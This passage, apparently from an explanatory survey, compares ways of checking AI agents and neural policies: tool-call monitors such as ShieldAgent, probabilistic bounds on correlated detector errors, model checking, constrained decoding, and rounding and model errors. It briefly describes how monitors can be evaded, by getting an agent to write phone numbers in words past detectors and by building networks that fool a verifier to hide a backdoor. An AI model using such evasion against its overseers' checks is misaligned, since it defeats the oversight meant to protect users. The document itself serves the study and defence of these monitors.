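| One prompt with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| One prompt per rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier monitor | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

Chen and colleagues report that ShieldAgent uses 64.7% fewer queries and 58.2% less time than checking every rule separately, but a single prompt takes a fifth of ShieldAgent's time. If the averages, like the dataset, cover equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, ShieldAgent misses about 13% of the unsafe runs. On three existing benchmarks, its accuracy was between 87% and 94%, though a single prompt reached 90% on one of them.

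ShieldAgent also gave feedback to an agent while the agent worked. The share of completed GitLab tasks in which the agent obeyed the policies rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. This was the largest improvement in any of the six environments, but the agent still broke a policy in about half of the GitLab tasks it completed.

### When detectors err together

ShieldAgent makes every predicate either true or false, which discards the detector's confidence. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can hide a risk. Suppose a classifier gives two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of mentioning a confidential client. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 flags neither. But the probability that at least one mentions the client is 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 otherwise.

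Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the probabilities and compute an upper bound on the chance of a violation. They write the policy in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules, and don't assume that errors are independent.

Suppose a monitor uses two detectors to scan outgoing files for personal data, and blocks a file if either detector flags it. Each detector misses personal data with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, both miss it, and the data gets out, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But if both detectors fail to recognise foreign phone numbers, for example, they may miss exactly the same files.

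If both detectors miss with probability m, then exactly one misses with probability 2(0.1 − m), and neither misses with probability 0.8 + m. These are valid probabilities for any m from 0 to 0.1, so without further information the upper bound on m is 0.1, at which the second detector adds no protection.

Perfectly matched errors aren't always the worst case. Suppose the detectors instead guard two different files, and a single miss is enough for a leak. The probability of a leak is then 0.2 − m, where m is the probability that both detectors miss. It is 0.19 if the errors are independent and highest, at 0.2, if they never coincide. The program therefore has to find the worst dependence between the errors for each rule and each sequence of actions.

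In the main example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent redacts a.txt, appends the result to b.txt, copies the combined file to res.txt and sends it to an outside address. The file a.txt is sensitive with probability 0.9, b.txt is sensitive with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data from a.txt survives only if redaction fails, so the probability of that is at most 0.1. Adding the 0.2 for b.txt gives an upper bound of 0.3 on the probability that the agent sends sensitive data. If the three events are independent, the probability is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. A monitor that blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more would therefore block this one if it used the bound, but not if it assumed independence.

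The exact calculation is a linear program that maximises the probability of a violation over every joint distribution that fits the given probabilities. It has one unknown for each combination of truth values, or about a trillion for 40 facts. The faster version keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, in a matrix that has 861 distinct entries for 40 facts. It requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite. Every joint distribution meets that condition, so the maximum can't fall below the true worst case. It can be too high, because some matrices that meet the conditions don't correspond to any distribution.

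### Results for the probabilistic monitor

Solko-Breslin and colleagues took 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 runs of tool-using agents from existing benchmarks, leaving out those with more than 12 facts and rules because the exact program couldn't handle them. They decided that an action should be blocked if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold. On the shell commands, with a threshold of 0.2, the fast method blocked all of these actions and no others. A simulation that assumed independence blocked 60% of them, and a monitor with a true/false cut-off for each predicate blocked 72%.

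The 60% overstates the harm from assuming independence because the simulation drew each detector's error rate from the whole range of possible values, while the worst case uses the top of that range. When the researchers later used the top of each range in the simulation, it blocked 96%.

Assuming independence can also cause unnecessary blocking. When the researchers declared all the input files positively correlated, 39% of the simulation's blocks at the same threshold were unnecessary, compared with 2% of the fast method's. Independence is the borderline case of positive correlation, so this test must have assumed a stronger link between the files.

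The fast method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run on average, compared with 1 to 7 seconds for Praline, an earlier tool that also gives sound bounds. On larger problems about leaks in cryptographic software, the fast method took 1.9 seconds and Praline took 0.3. The error rates in the agent tests were random numbers, so the results show that the calculation is accurate and fast, but not how many real leaks it would prevent.

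The bound also becomes useless over long runs. If an agent merges 50 files that are each sensitive with probability 0.02, the worst-case probability that the merged file is sensitive is 1, although it would be 0.64 if the files were independent. The method also requires a specification of what every tool does to the data, which nobody can write in advance for an agent that writes its own scripts. Finally, it assumes that attackers can't influence the detectors' errors. If an attacker persuades the agent to spell out phone numbers in words, a miss rate of 0.1 measured on ordinary files no longer applies.

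### Model-checking a language model's choices

A monitor checks one run at a time. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) compute the probability of a violation over all runs, using a language model as the policy in an MDP. They describe each state to the model in a prompt, convert its answer into an action, and build the induced Markov chain with COOL-MC, as for other networks. Storm then computes the probability from the chain. If an answer names no valid action, they substitute a default action, so the result applies to the model together with its prompt and the program that converts its answers into actions.

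They tested five small open models with 1.5 to about 8 billion parameters on three tasks. For comparison, they also checked networks trained by reinforcement learning:

| Task | Violation | Probability for the language models | Reachable states | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Runs out of fuel | 0 for two, 1 for three | 6 to 11 | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | Falls into the water | 0 for one, 0.96 to 0.98 for four | 4 to 17 | 0.18 |
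| Stock market | Goes bankrupt | 0 for three, 0.15 for one, one unfinished | 48 to 691 | 0 |

Mistral has the only perfect score on Frozen Lake, but it can reach just four states. The shortest route to the goal passes through seven squares, so Mistral never reaches the goal, which is why it doesn't fall into the water.

Running the language models took almost all the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake and reached the five-hour limit on the stock market. The larger models that companies deploy would be even slower on the same computer.

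The method also requires a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues arranged by fixing its random seed. Users normally receive randomly sampled answers, and the Crazy Climber result described earlier shows how much sampling can matter. The model must also choose its action based only on the current state, which in practice rules out a typical office agent whose prompt includes the whole conversation.

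### Policies that language models write

A language model can also write a small policy, which then runs without it. In Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro write the weights of small neural networks as lists of numbers, with no training. They receive the MDP's code and the requirement. Two ReLU units are enough to test a condition such as "at least 4 units of fuel":

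ReLU(fuel − 3) − ReLU(fuel − 4)

This is 1 if the fuel is 4 or more and 0 otherwise, as long as fuel is a whole number. Additional network units combine such tests into rules. Storm checks the finished network and reports the probability to the language model, which can then edit the weights.

The three tasks were Frozen Lake, a stock market task with 14,551 states, and a taxi task with 8,560 states in which the taxi must complete two jobs. In all 18 runs, the first network the pipeline accepted reached the best probability that any policy could achieve. Although the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units, 40 of the language models' 95 answers contained a network of the wrong shape, usually with one row too many or too few.

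Model checking revealed faults that other tests would have missed. Two of the six taxi networks completed two jobs with probability 1 but three jobs with probability 0. In another experiment, the taxi had to finish both jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this rule with probability 1 although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states, because only the actions in states that the taxi reaches affect this probability. The language model then corrected the network using a list of optimal actions, which raised the share of states with an optimal action to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the rule to 0. After one round of feedback from the model checker Storm, the probability was 1 again.

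These guarantees require a complete MDP of the task. Building one is realistic for a taxi on a grid, but nobody has one for an office worker's inbox.

### Steering text with a distilled circuit

Another approach changes the text while the model writes it. Suppose a reply must not contain the phone number 555-0199. The simplest method, *local masking*, removes any next token that would immediately break the rule. The model can still write "555-019" before the mask blocks the final 9, so the reader sees almost the whole number.

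A better method would look ahead and favour tokens that make a violation unlikely later. This requires the probability that the rest of the text will obey the rule, which is a sum over exponentially many continuations. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, approximate it with a tractable circuit. Their system, Ctrl-G, has three steps:

1. Generate many texts with the language model and train a *hidden Markov model* (HMM) to imitate them. An HMM moves between hidden states at random, and each state has its own probabilities for the next token. It is a simple kind of probabilistic circuit.
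2. Write the constraint α as a finite automaton, which reads the text token by token and accepts or rejects it.
3. At each position, multiply the language model's probability for each possible next token by the HMM's probability that the finished text will satisfy α, then rescale:

P(next | text, α) ∝ P_LM(next | text) · P_HMM(α | text, next)

The automaton and the HMM both read the text from left to right, so their circuits are compatible and a program can compute the second factor exactly for the HMM. This takes time proportional to n·m·h² for a text of n tokens, an automaton with m connections, and an HMM with h hidden states. The HMM described in *Weighted Model Counting Problems in the Context of LLMs* (Van den Broeck, 2026) has 32,768 hidden states and two billion parameters.

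Suppose a customer-service model gives "call" a probability of 0.6 and "email" 0.4 as the next word. The HMM estimates that the rest of the reply will avoid the phone number with probability 0.2 after "call" and 0.9 after "email". Ctrl-G multiplies the two probabilities for each word, which gives 0.12 and 0.36, and rescales the results to sum to 1, so it writes "call" with probability 0.25 and "email" with 0.75. If the true chance of avoiding the number after "call" is 0.5, the correct probability of writing "call" is 0.45.

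The finished text is guaranteed to satisfy the automaton because the second factor is exactly 0 for any token that would make this impossible, however inaccurate the HMM is elsewhere. The distribution of texts is only approximate, since an inaccurate HMM makes some permitted replies too common and others too rare, as with "call" above. Van den Broeck describes the formula as "abusing Bayes' rule" because its two factors come from different models. For the same reason, an auditor can't report the HMM's probability of breaking the rule as the language model's own.

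The guarantee also applies only to what the automaton reads. An automaton that bans "555-0199" accepts the same number written in words. An automaton for tool calls can be more useful, for example by requiring every email address to end in the company's domain. For that tool, this enforces the "outside the organisation" part of the privacy rule exactly and without a detector, but it doesn't cover a script that sends data by another route. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that finite automata can't describe most programming languages, in which brackets can nest to any depth.

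Local masking doesn't guarantee compliance with rules that require something to appear. According to Dang, Song and colleagues' *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), a model can keep opening brackets, each of them valid, until it reaches its length limit with none of them closed. They know of no production system that prevents this. Their method also removes tokens from which no valid ending fits in the remaining length, which guarantees a valid result. This guarantee needs only the automaton, and they add an HMM to bring the distribution closer to the correct one.

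Hidden Markov models (HMMs) often fail to use the context. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) found that an HMM made almost the same predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" as after the same words about an employee, although "season" is much more likely for a coach. They used the language model's internal activations to set the probabilities of the HMM's hidden states, which added 14% to the running time. Every output then met constraints on its form, such as containing given keywords. But toxicity, which only a learned classifier can recognise, was reduced rather than eliminated, with the average score falling from 0.254 to 0.015.

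## How scale trades against precision

Exact checks usually need a small enough problem and access to the policy's weights or a full model of its environment. Sampling works on a policy of any size but can't show that a violation is impossible. The entries under "Largest case" are the largest figures from the earlier sections. Comparing them makes little sense, since a million states and a million parameters are difficult for different reasons.

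| Method | Access to the policy | Model of the surroundings | What it returns | Largest case | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable circuit | Action probabilities, or records of decisions | Distribution over situations | Exact probability | Ahmed and colleagues: rules over 4,130 classes | Circuit too large to build |
| Yes/no verifier | Weights | Set of allowed inputs | Proof or counterexample | Ladner and colleagues: 138 million parameters | Runs out of time |
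| Division into boxes | Weights | Distribution over inputs | Guaranteed range | Li, Chen and colleagues: nine inputs | Range too wide to use |
| Model checking of the induced chain | Answers to queries | Complete MDP | Probability, to a chosen numerical precision | Gross and Spieker: 40,960 states | Too many reachable states |
| Predicate abstraction | Weights | Rules of the system, as formulas | Verdict or guaranteed range | Vinzent and colleagues: two hidden layers of 64 units | Runs out of time or memory |
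| Certificate | Weights | Equations of motion and noise | Proof of safety, or upper bound on the risk | Mandal and colleagues: spacecraft docking from 5 metres | No certificate found, or a loose bound |
| Plain sampling | Ability to run it | Simulator or test site | Estimate with a stated chance of error | Gros and colleagues: almost 150 million states | Rare violations never appear |
| Importance sampling | Ability to run it | Real probability of each test situation | Estimate with a stated chance of error | Yang and colleagues: rates down to 10⁻⁹ | Proposal misses a kind of violation |
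| Monitor for tool calls | Proposed actions | None, or a description of each tool | Verdict on each action | Chen and colleagues: 3,110 recorded runs | Wrong detector or wrong translation |

Verifying a large network can still be easy. For example, some of the problems for the network with 138 million parameters involve changing only a single pixel. By contrast, the rocket controller has only nine inputs, but one of its guaranteed ranges was 65 percentage points wide.

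### What determines the cost

A query to a circuit takes time proportional to the circuit's size, which depends on how densely the rule connects its variables. Raising the treewidth by one doubles the bound on that size. For a yes/no verifier, each ReLU that remains undecided after bound propagation can double the number of cases. When a method divides the input space into boxes, each additional input roughly doubles the number of boxes along the boundary between compliance and violation. A model checker has to visit every state the policy can reach. For plain sampling, the amount of computation is the length of a run divided by the violation rate that the auditor wants to rule out.

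The number of parameters is not on this list, because it mainly affects how long one query takes.

More precision can bring very little benefit. In the digit-sum test by Manginas and colleagues, the exact variant certified barely more examples than the relaxed one.

### When exact checking takes less work than sampling

The ten-sensor controller from the first section has 1,024 possible readings. Running the controller on all of them and adding up the probabilities of those where it violates the rule takes 1,024 queries and gives the exact probability of a violation, 1/1,024. Estimating this probability from random readings to within a tenth of its value, at 95% confidence, takes about 393,000 queries.

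With 30 sensors, however, sampling takes far fewer queries than listing every reading. There are more than a billion possible readings, but 3,000 random ones without a violation are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the violation probability is below 0.1%. For this limit, listing every reading takes fewer queries than sampling for up to 11 sensors. For a limit of one in a million, which requires three million samples without a violation, that threshold rises to 21 sensors. Exact checking therefore becomes more attractive as the tolerable violation rate falls. Circuits and solvers make it practical for more sensors because they process many readings at once.

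For one ACAS Xu network, computing the exact violation rate of 0.15% took more than 12 hours. Testing a million random inputs on a network this small would take seconds and give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.142% to 0.158%. An engineer who can accept a 5% chance that the interval misses the true rate has little reason to wait for the exact figure.

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled many ACAS Xu problems in about two seconds each. When it proves that no violation exists, no amount of sampling can replace that proof, because even a billion samples without a violation would still be consistent with a violation rate of three in a billion.

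### Exact and sampled search in the same circuits

Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2023), in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*, compared the two approaches directly. They studied classifiers that may have to decide with some information missing. Let d be a favourable decision, y what the classifier already knows about a person, and x one or more sensitive attributes, such as race or marital status. Then x and y form a *discrimination pattern* if

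|P(d | x, y) − P(d | y)| > δ

Suppose people with a certain job have a 60% chance of getting a loan, but the chance falls to 45% for those who also disclose that they are unmarried. This pattern's score is 0.15, so it breaks the rule if δ is 0.1. Each yes/no feature can be true, false or unknown, so every added feature triples the number of partial descriptions to check.

The exact search builds descriptions one feature at a time. At each step, it computes an upper bound on the score of every pattern that extends the current description, and abandons the branch if the bound is too low. Computing the bound can take time proportional to the square of the circuit's size, and it requires a deterministic circuit with a suitable structure. The sampling search also adds one feature at a time, but picks it at random, favouring features that immediately give a high score. It needs only a few ordinary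 passes through the circuit per step.

Selvam and colleagues learned circuits from three datasets: COMPAS, used to predict reoffending, and Income and Adult, both used to predict income levels. On COMPAS, the exact search took 24.4 seconds to find the highest-scoring pattern and prove that no other scores higher, while listing every pattern took 40.2 seconds. On Income and Adult, the search still had to visit about 80% of the possible patterns.

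They then gave both searches the same short time limit:

| Dataset | Time limit | Patterns above 0.05, exact | Patterns above 0.05, sampling | Highest score, exact | Highest score, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3 s | 347 | 751 | 0.224 | 0.223 |
| Income | 5 s | 209 | 1,090 | 0.108 | 0.166 |
| Adult | 600 s | 37,000 | 113,000 | 0.673 | 0.687 |

Sampling found two to five times as many patterns as exact search, but the exact search was interrupted, so the "exact" columns don't show what it finds when it finishes. The COMPAS circuit has 2,338 patterns above 0.05, so sampling missed about two-thirds of them in its three seconds.

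Many of the missed patterns probably resemble ones that sampling found, so a better test is how many of the *Pareto optimal* patterns it finds. A pattern is Pareto optimal if no other pattern beats it on both score and the share of people affected. The COMPAS circuit has 38 of these. Sampling reported 30, of which 27 were correct, so it missed 11. The other three looked optimal only because sampling had not found the patterns that beat them.

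Another experiment measured how many patterns sampling examines before it finds the worst one. On average, it examined 17 times fewer patterns than a full listing on Income, 26 times fewer on COMPAS and 48 times fewer on Adult. But the program stopped when it reached the highest score, which the researchers already knew from the exact search, so an auditor without that score wouldn't know when to stop.

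Unlike an ordinary random audit, this kind of sampling gives no confidence interval, because the search deliberately favors some features, and Selvam and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee about what it misses. Any pattern it finds is real, so a sensible auditor might sample first and use exact search only if sampling finds none.

Checking a weaker rule also saves time, but it loses precision in a different way. After one attempt to repair bias in the COMPAS data, the rates of favourable decisions for different groups were within 1.4 percentage points of each other, but the circuit learned from the repaired data still had 894 discrimination patterns above 0.05.

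### Complexity theory after October 2026

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution when each of its clauses is an "or" of at most three variables or negated variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that also counts the solutions, and reports that an internal Claude model found the algorithm's core without human input. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

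The new algorithms need at most

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, apart from a smaller factor, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) tends to zero as n grows, which is what refutes the hypothesis, but it does so extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and C set to 1, it is 1.05 for a thousand variables, which is worse than trying all 2ⁿ assignments, and 0.97 for a million. The real constants are far larger than 1.

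The hardness results in the earlier sections did not use the hypothesis, so they still hold. A proof of NP-hardness or #P-hardness translates one problem into another, without any assumption about how many steps either one takes. Finding a violating input of a ReLU network is therefore still NP-hard, and counting all such inputs is still #P-hard. Proofs that no small circuit of a certain type exists, such as Leland and Choi's for deterministic circuits, also still hold, because they are about the number of nodes in a circuit rather than the number of steps in an algorithm.

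Proofs that assumed the hypothesis no longer establish their results, though complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) stresses that the results may still be true. Fortnow also explains that the algorithm doesn't speed up every NP problem. For example, it doesn't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is probably true of neural networks, because a 3-SAT formula would have to describe every multiplication digit by digit. A network with 300 ReLUs would therefore become a formula with far more than 300 variables.

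*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the lost results survive in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves every formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because dividing the exponent by √(log n) saves less than dividing it by any fixed power of n.

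Their method turns a translation between problems into a lower bound on running time. Suppose a fast program translates 3-SAT formulas with s variables and clauses in total into instances of another problem, and some measure k of those instances is at most about s^b. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm can then solve the other problem in

2^(k^(1/b − ε))

steps, even with an additional factor that is polynomial in the input's length. The proof by Katz and colleagues that network verification is NP-hard uses a fixed number of ReLUs for each variable and clause, so with k as the number of ReLUs, b is 1. If the hypothesis is true, no complete verifier can finish within 2^(k^0.99) steps on every network. The refuted hypothesis would have given 2^(ck), which for practical purposes is hardly different.

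A similar hypothesis covers counting, and it is a safer assumption, because anyone who can count a formula's solutions also knows whether it has one. From it, Brunner and colleagues derive the same kind of lower bound for counting the solutions of formulas with only two literals per clause. This is relevant to lists of simple prohibitions. The car's rule, for example, is

(¬red ∨ ¬accelerate) ∧ (¬car_ahead ∨ ¬accelerate)

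A program can quickly find an assignment that satisfies a long list of such clauses, but counting all the satisfying assignments can be very slow in the worst case. Computing the probability of compliance is at least as hard as counting them.

None of this has changed practical solvers. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's proved bound beats those of the best earlier counting algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the threshold was about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lowered it to about 2^420, which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proved that, for 3-SAT formulas in general, no algorithm built on the same grid construction can gain anything below about 2^6,000 variables.

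Most practical solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*, which records the cause of each dead end as a new clause so that the search never repeats it. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm "will never beat" this method. Vidal and Ferry attribute the progress of mixed-integer solvers to faster hardware and decades of small improvements in many components, and they expect further gains from running linear programs on graphics processors.

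### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

The deployed system may differ from the mathematical model that an exact method checks. For example, most proofs about neural networks assume real-number arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation.

In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, a computer can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. Suppose a controller computes its braking signal as

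(16,777,216 + s) − 16,777,216

where s is 1 if there is a stop sign and 0 otherwise. Over the real numbers, the result is always s, so a verifier can prove that the car brakes at every sign. On the computer, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, the signal is always 0, and the car never brakes. If the program did the subtraction before adding s, the car would brake correctly. The order of operations can differ between chips and software libraries, so a network may obey a rule on one machine and break it on another.

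Researchers have exploited such errors in real verifiers. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks that the verifier MIPVerify wrongly certified as robust, and showed that the same trick could hide a backdoor. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found inputs that ordinary trained image classifiers misclassified, inside regions that a complete verifier had declared safe. They searched near images that only just passed the verifier's test, where a tiny error is enough to change the result.

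There are several remedies:

- **Outward rounding.** The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its own rounding can't hide a violation.
- **A safety margin.** If rounding can change the network's output by at most 0.001 and the rule forbids outputs above 1.5, the verifier proves that the output over the real numbers never exceeds 1.499.
- **Exact modelling of the rounding.** The formula describes the computer's arithmetic digit by digit. This is the most precise remedy, but it makes the formula much larger and ties the proof to one order of operations.
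- **Integer arithmetic.** A network that uses only whole numbers within the computer's range has no rounding errors, although converting an existing network changes its behaviour, so the proof has to be about the converted version.

Zombori and colleagues also suggested adding very small random changes to the weights. This disrupts their own attack but does not guarantee protection against others.

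Rounding is unlikely to matter for an ordinary network that passes a check by a wide margin. It matters more when the developer has a reason to deceive the verifier or when the result is very close to the limit.

### Errors in the model of the environment

A wrong model of the environment can produce much larger errors than rounding. The delivery robot described earlier had a 0.1 chance of ever falling off the ramp. If the ramp is wet and the probability of a fall is 0.02 per step instead of 0.01, that chance rises to 0.02 / 0.11, or about 0.18. A model checker that still uses 0.01 will compute 0.1, which is correct to six decimal places for the old model but too low for the wet ramp.

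Small errors also accumulate over long runs. Suppose that at every step the model's distribution over next states is within total variation distance ε of the real one. The probability of a violation within n steps can then be wrong by up to

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

A model error of only 0.00001 per step compounds to about 0.095 over 10,000 steps. Verifying a rule that allows a violation in one run out of a hundred would therefore require an even more accurate model.

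For a single decision, an error in the input distribution has the same effect. In the earlier fog and ice example, the violation probability was 0.0006. In a winter with ice on 2% of trips instead of 0.1%, it would be 0.0101, about 17 times as high.

The numbers in a model often come from observation, so even an exact method may depend on sampling. To estimate the robot's 0.01 chance of falling per step to within a tenth of its value, at 95% confidence, an engineer needs records of about 38,000 steps. An auditor could instead run the robot and count the falls. Estimating the 0.1 chance of ever falling with the same relative accuracy takes about 3,500 runs averaging ten steps, or 35,000 steps. The model saves no testing for this one policy, but the engineer can reuse it for another policy if the records cover the actions that policy takes.

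If the uncertainty in the model is known, an interval MDP gives a range that holds for every environment consistent with the data. This range can be wide, as in the board game with an uncertain die. Engineers can also compare the model with what happens in use and repeat the verification when observed frequencies fall outside the assumed ranges.

Sampling in a simulator can produce the same errors, because the simulator is also a model. Testing in the real environment avoids these errors as long as conditions stay the same, but a violation during testing does real damage.
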